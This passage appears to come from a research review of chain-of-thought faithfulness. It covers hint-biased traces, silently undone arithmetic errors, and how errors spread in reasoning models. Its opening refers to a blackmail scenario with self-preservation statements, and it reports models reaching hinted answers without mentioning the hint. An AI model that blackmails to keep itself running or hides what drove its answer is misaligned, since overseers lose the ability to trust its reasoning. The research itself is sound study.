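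In the blackmail scenario, the ordinary measure gave all kinds of sentence roughly equal importance. Under the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan mattered more than the rest, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and stopped reappearing after one to four deletions. A value in a calculation would probably be very resilient, because the next step needs it. If a model kept rewriting 3 × 12 = 36 after each deletion, that would be good evidence that it needs the value written down, although each rewriting would be a recomputation.

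#### Wrong reasoning in the model's own words

Macar and colleagues also got a model to write misleading text itself. They gave a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they took one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, prefilled the first part of the trace and let the model continue 100 times.

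The more of the trace the researchers prefilled, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The model therefore followed its own biased text even after the hint was gone. Since the researchers chose questions where the hint worked, the size of the effect is weak evidence about questions in general. Traces written with a hint contained "Wait" 30% less often. An error planted in an otherwise normal trace leaves the usual checking in place, so it may be easier for the model to catch than a mistake that grew out of biased reasoning.

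### Errors that models make and silently undo

In ordinary generation, the counterpart of a silent recovery is a restoration error, where the model made the mistake itself. The term comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which describes calculations as computation graphs. Each node is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the nodes include the digits, the one-digit products and the carry. A restored value is a correct node that depends on a wrong one.

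Dziri and colleagues expected early errors to build up. The accuracy of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 fell from almost perfect to almost zero as the problems grew, which fits this. They also showed that models can get part of an answer right without the steps. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can write it correctly despite any number of mistakes in earlier steps. One correct digit after a wrong step is therefore weak evidence that the model redid the whole calculation.

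In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues searched ordinary output for restoration errors, without planting any. Five models without long-reasoning training answered over 20,000 problems from GSM8K, MATH (a collection of competition problems) and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the responses in several passes. It kept those with a correct final answer, marked steps with mistakes, and looked for mistakes that a later step had silently corrected. The table gives these cases as a share of each model's correct responses.

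| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, maths and physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12% | 2.07% | 2.14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04% | 1.97% | 0.94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.01% | 1.85% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.08% | 1.14% | 0.70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |

One GSM8K case shows what the judge was looking for. Bernadette wants to arrive 5 minutes before Wayne, and her drive takes 16 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it wrote the correct 21 minutes, without ever noting that the 9 was a mistake. Other examples are less convincing. For instance, GPT-4o wrote the faulty equation y = 2 × y and later used the intended y = 2 × 70, but the faulty version may only have been careless notation.

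Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result. They attribute the cases they found to contamination, meaning the models had probably seen the problems in training and remembered the answers. This is possible, since the problems were all public before the models' training data ended. But the direct evidence is thin, consisting of two newer models reciting problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition that was not part of the test. A remembered answer would be neither copied from the trace nor recomputed.

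#### Two claims about how common they are

Barez and colleagues write that silent corrections "appear frequently in multi-step maths problems". They cite only Arcuschin and colleagues for this, whose figures don't support the word "frequently". Elsewhere they mention Lanham's experiments as evidence of silent correction, but Lanham and her co-authors planted the errors. Those results show that a model can recover from an error, but not how often it makes and corrects its own errors in ordinary use.

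*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) provides an independent figure that is also low. In its arithmetic experiments, 1.2% of samples had a wrong intermediate step but a right final answer. This count may also include corrections the model stated openly and mistakes that no later step needed, so the share of silent corrections could be even lower.

Restoration errors are therefore rare in correct solutions, but this doesn't show that models rarely undo their mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 20 of 1,000 problems, silently undoes 10 of those mistakes and gets only the other 10 problems wrong. Restoration errors then appear in 10 of its 990 correct solutions, about 1%, even though it undid half of its mistakes. Suppose another model makes a mistake in 200 of the problems and also undoes 10. Its rate is 10 of 810, about 1.2%, even though it carried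 95% of its mistakes through to a wrong answer. To tell these models apart, researchers would also have to count the mistakes in the wrong solutions, which Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out.

### How a model's own errors spread

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group that trained a small Qwen model on multiplication) studied errors that lead to wrong answers. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model problems from AMC and AIME, two US mathematics competitions. They split each trace at its blank lines, and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was logically valid given the problem and the earlier segments. People checked some of these judgements. A failure onset is a place where an invalid segment follows a valid one.

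Over 85% of the failures began in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the traces analysed for failures, only one segment was invalid. After a failure began, the model usually wrote many more segments that were individually plausible and consistent with the mistake. The researchers call this an epistemic spiral.

A trace would look like this if the model copied its own wrong values, since each later step would be right for the numbers it used. But the judge looked at the logic of whole segments, and many mistakes on competition problems are wrong assumptions or methods, with no number to copy. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the wrong segment would change the later ones. So the pattern is consistent with copying, but it doesn't show that the model read the later values from the text.

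Errors are probably less concentrated at the start than they appear, because wrong traces were much longer than right ones and most of the extra length came after the mistake. An error in the sixth segment of a ten-segment trace is 60% of the way through. If the model then writes another 30 segments trying to make sense of its result, the same error is only 15% of the way through. Counting the segments from the start of the trace to the error, without dividing by the trace's length, would show how early the mistakes occur.

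The mistakes also came with signs of uncertainty. For each token, the researchers measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ P(v) · log P(v), over all possible next tokens v,

which is low when the model strongly prefers one token and high when it spreads its probability over many. The average over a segment rose sharply at failure onsets and stayed higher in invalid segments than in valid ones. Experimenters usually plant errors without regard to this, for example at a fixed point in the trace. Many planted errors must therefore land where the model was confident of the right value, whereas its own mistakes come where it was unsure. This is a further reason to expect more recovery from planted errors.

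#### Rescuing a failed trace

The researchers then had the model continue several times from the last valid segment before each failure onset. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new attempt reached the right answer, so the model had gone wrong on a problem it was able to solve from that point. More attempts could raise this figure, which comes from one small model.

For the remaining traces, the model may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may have needed more attempts. Either way, an experimenter who planted an error in those problems would learn little from a wrong answer. The correctness filter is meant to exclude such cases.

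The new attempts behind the 20% began before the error, so the text no longer contained the invalid segment. They show that the model could have avoided the error, but not that it could have recovered after writing it, so the 20% is not a recovery rate. To test recovery, the researchers would have had to start new attempts just after the invalid segment and compare the two success rates. If the model succeeded about as often from either point, the written error would have had little effect on it.

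*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* makes the nearest available comparison between planted errors and models' own errors, but it doesn't fill this gap because it concerns wrong conclusions rather than single steps, and the models' own errors were on harder problems than the planted ones.
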